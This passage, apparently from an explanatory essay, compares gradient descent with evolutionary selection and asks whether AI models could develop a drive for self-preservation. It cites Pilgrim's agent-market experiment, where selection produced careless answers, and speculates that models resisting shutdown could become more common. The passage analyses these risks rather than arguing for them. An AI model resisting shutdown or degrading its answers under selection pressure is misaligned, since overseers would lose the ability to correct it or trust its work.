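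If 10% of programs copy themselves twice as fast as the rest, the average fitness is 1.1, and their share rises to 0.1 × 2 / 1.1, or about 18%. Any trait that leads to more copies can increase in this way. Gradient descent favors a trait that would help a model avoid deletion only if the trait also reduces the error. There is no population of competing models, and no model overwrites another in memory during training.

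*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) treats the two processes as more alike, describing gradient descent as a force that selects among patterns in the random initial weights. The comparison is reasonable, but these patterns survive because they reduce the error, so their survival is little evidence of whether the model as a whole will try to survive. Boudry quotes the researcher Eric Drexler, who similarly distinguishes selecting parts of a system from exposing whole systems to survival pressures.

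Selection among whole systems can still happen after training, when people decide which models to release, copy or build on. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models a future in which AI programs design their descendants while people control fitness by allocating computing power. Developers produce far fewer generations of models than Avida does of programs. Boudry argues that, unless someone programmed it, a drive for self-preservation would take thousands of generations of blind selection to evolve.

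Pilgrim's experiment suggests that this may be too confident. In the market that charged for tokens, about two agents went bankrupt per round, or 50 over a run, so the software replaced the population of 20 only about two and a half times. That was enough for accuracy to collapse. Claude could already give short, careless answers, so selection did not have to create that ability. Similarly, a model that has learned from human writing how characters resist shutdown can already produce much of that behaviour, and selection would only have to make the prompts or models that bring it out more common.
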